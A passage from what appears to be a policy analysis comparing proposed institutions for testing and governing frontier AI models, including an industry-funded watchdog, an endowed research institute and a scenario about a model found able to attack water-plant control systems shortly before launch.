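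Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Nguyen and colleagues add that the White House was soon reviewing a similar proposal, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved. Google would help pay for the body and have to pass its tests, but it could also gain from rules that its open-source rivals, especially in China, would find harder to meet.

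Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the firms whose securities they rated, a practice that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. They doubt that an independent majority on the board would be enough, since its members' interests can change. They also warn that with voluntary access the body could examine only what developers chose to show it, and that a store of unreleased models from every laboratory would attract spies.

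Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose dividing the work and the funding. Public-interest organisations would conduct the evaluations. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, but only non-industry money would fund the writing of standards. Developers would commit money and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models used only inside the company. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so they know the institutions involved. All three now work at think tanks, and their plan would give such organisations an important role.

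This division would reduce developers' influence over the standards but not over access during the voluntary stage, when a developer that disliked a result could still decline to renew the agreement. Hassabis replies that testing can become compulsory later, although a developer that expected this might use the voluntary stage to argue for easier tests.

### An endowed institute that doesn't need models

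In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) proposes a private institute whose funders couldn't withdraw their money. It would have about 14 resident scholars, cost about $12 million a year and be located away from political capitals. If it spent 4 percent of its endowment each year, it would need about $300 million to start. The scholars would choose their own questions and study how developers and governments behave, without access to private models or training data.

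The scholars would draw mainly on public sources and publish their findings for governments and everyone else. They might examine whether companies' safety policies change their behavior, or establish the facts after an incident. Wallsten models the proposal on the RAND Corporation, whose researchers helped develop ideas such as deterrence in the early decades of nuclear weapons.

Wallsten heads the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, so he is recommending more investment in the kind of work he does. He argues mainly from the fragility of other institutions, noting that the US AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years in its original form and that Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. He says the American institute was "dismantled", which is too strong because its successor still tests models. But the White House did stop that successor from publishing its model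 assessments, and it couldn't stop an endowed institute from publishing by threatening its budget.

The proposal has a serious limitation for a government that wants to know what next month's model can do, because the scholars would have no model to test. Wallsten answers that they would study incentives and institutions instead. They could, for instance, check whether a testing institute had softened its reports or whether developers had given the access they promised. The proposed institute would be a useful critic of UK AISI or the AI Office but couldn't replace either.

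### A dangerous ability two weeks before release

Suppose that 14 days before a launch, a tester discovers that a new model can find and exploit flaws in the control systems of water plants with little human help. The developer's filters block most such requests, but a patient attacker can get around them, and better filters will take a month to build. The tester works for whichever body is being considered, except that the endowed institute has no access to the model, so in that case one of the developer's employees makes the discovery.

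| Design | Who learns before launch | Who can stop the launch | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI today | Developer, UK AISI, ministers | Developer | Bad publicity and a worse relationship with ministers |
| Institute that can demand models | Developer, institute, ministers | Developer | The same, plus a penalty if it refuses further access |
| Regulator advised by an institute | Developer, institute, regulator, ministers | Regulator | Delay, and a penalty if it launches anyway |
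| One authority with a firewall | Developer, technical staff, officials who control releases | Authority | Delay, and possibly a fine |
| Industry-funded body | Developer, the body, federal agencies that help with testing | Developer at first, and the body once testing is compulsory | Delay, or a leak to competitors |
| Endowed institute | Developer | Developer | Criticism after launch |

An ordinary case would not finish in the two weeks before launch, because the European Commission gives developers at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. A regulator would need to order a temporary delay first and hear the developer's arguments afterwards, as the AI Act allows in urgent cases. If the tester turned out to be wrong, the developer could lose a month's sales to a competitor, so the institute would have to spend some of its 14 days repeating the test.

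With an institute that can demand models, the developer could launch on schedule. Ministers could use the two weeks to warn water companies, and the institute could insist on testing the final filters. This would limit the damage if plants could repair their systems quickly, but many would need more than two weeks.

Under Hassabis's plan, a model that arrived 30 days before launch would have spent just over half its review period with the testers. In the voluntary stage, the body could only ask for a delay, though Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that it could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. A developer might accept a delay more readily if its rivals were waiting too, but competitors who agree on launch dates may break competition law. British water companies would hear about the danger only if the developer or the American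 government told the British government. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments, partly so that other countries would trust the results.

The firewall protects information that a developer volunteers. In this case the authority's own tester made the discovery, so enforcement staff could use it to ask whether the developer had assessed the risks properly.

The designs differ in other ways if the developer's own staff find the ability first and no government has tested for it. Managers could tell a research-only institute to get help with the filters, at little risk to the launch. Under a separate regulator, reporting would probably delay the launch, so they might stay silent and hope nobody else noticed, unless the penalty for silence was high. With a firewall, they would still face the delay but could avoid a fine by reporting. The industry-funded body could get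 other developers to wait too, but it could also fail their model.

If the managers decided to keep quiet, outsiders would learn of the finding before launch only if another tester reproduced it or an employee spoke up. Former employees of AI companies told the business committee that contracts and financial pressure can discourage staff from raising concerns. An engineer who knew about the water plants might lose a lot of money by calling any of the bodies in the table.
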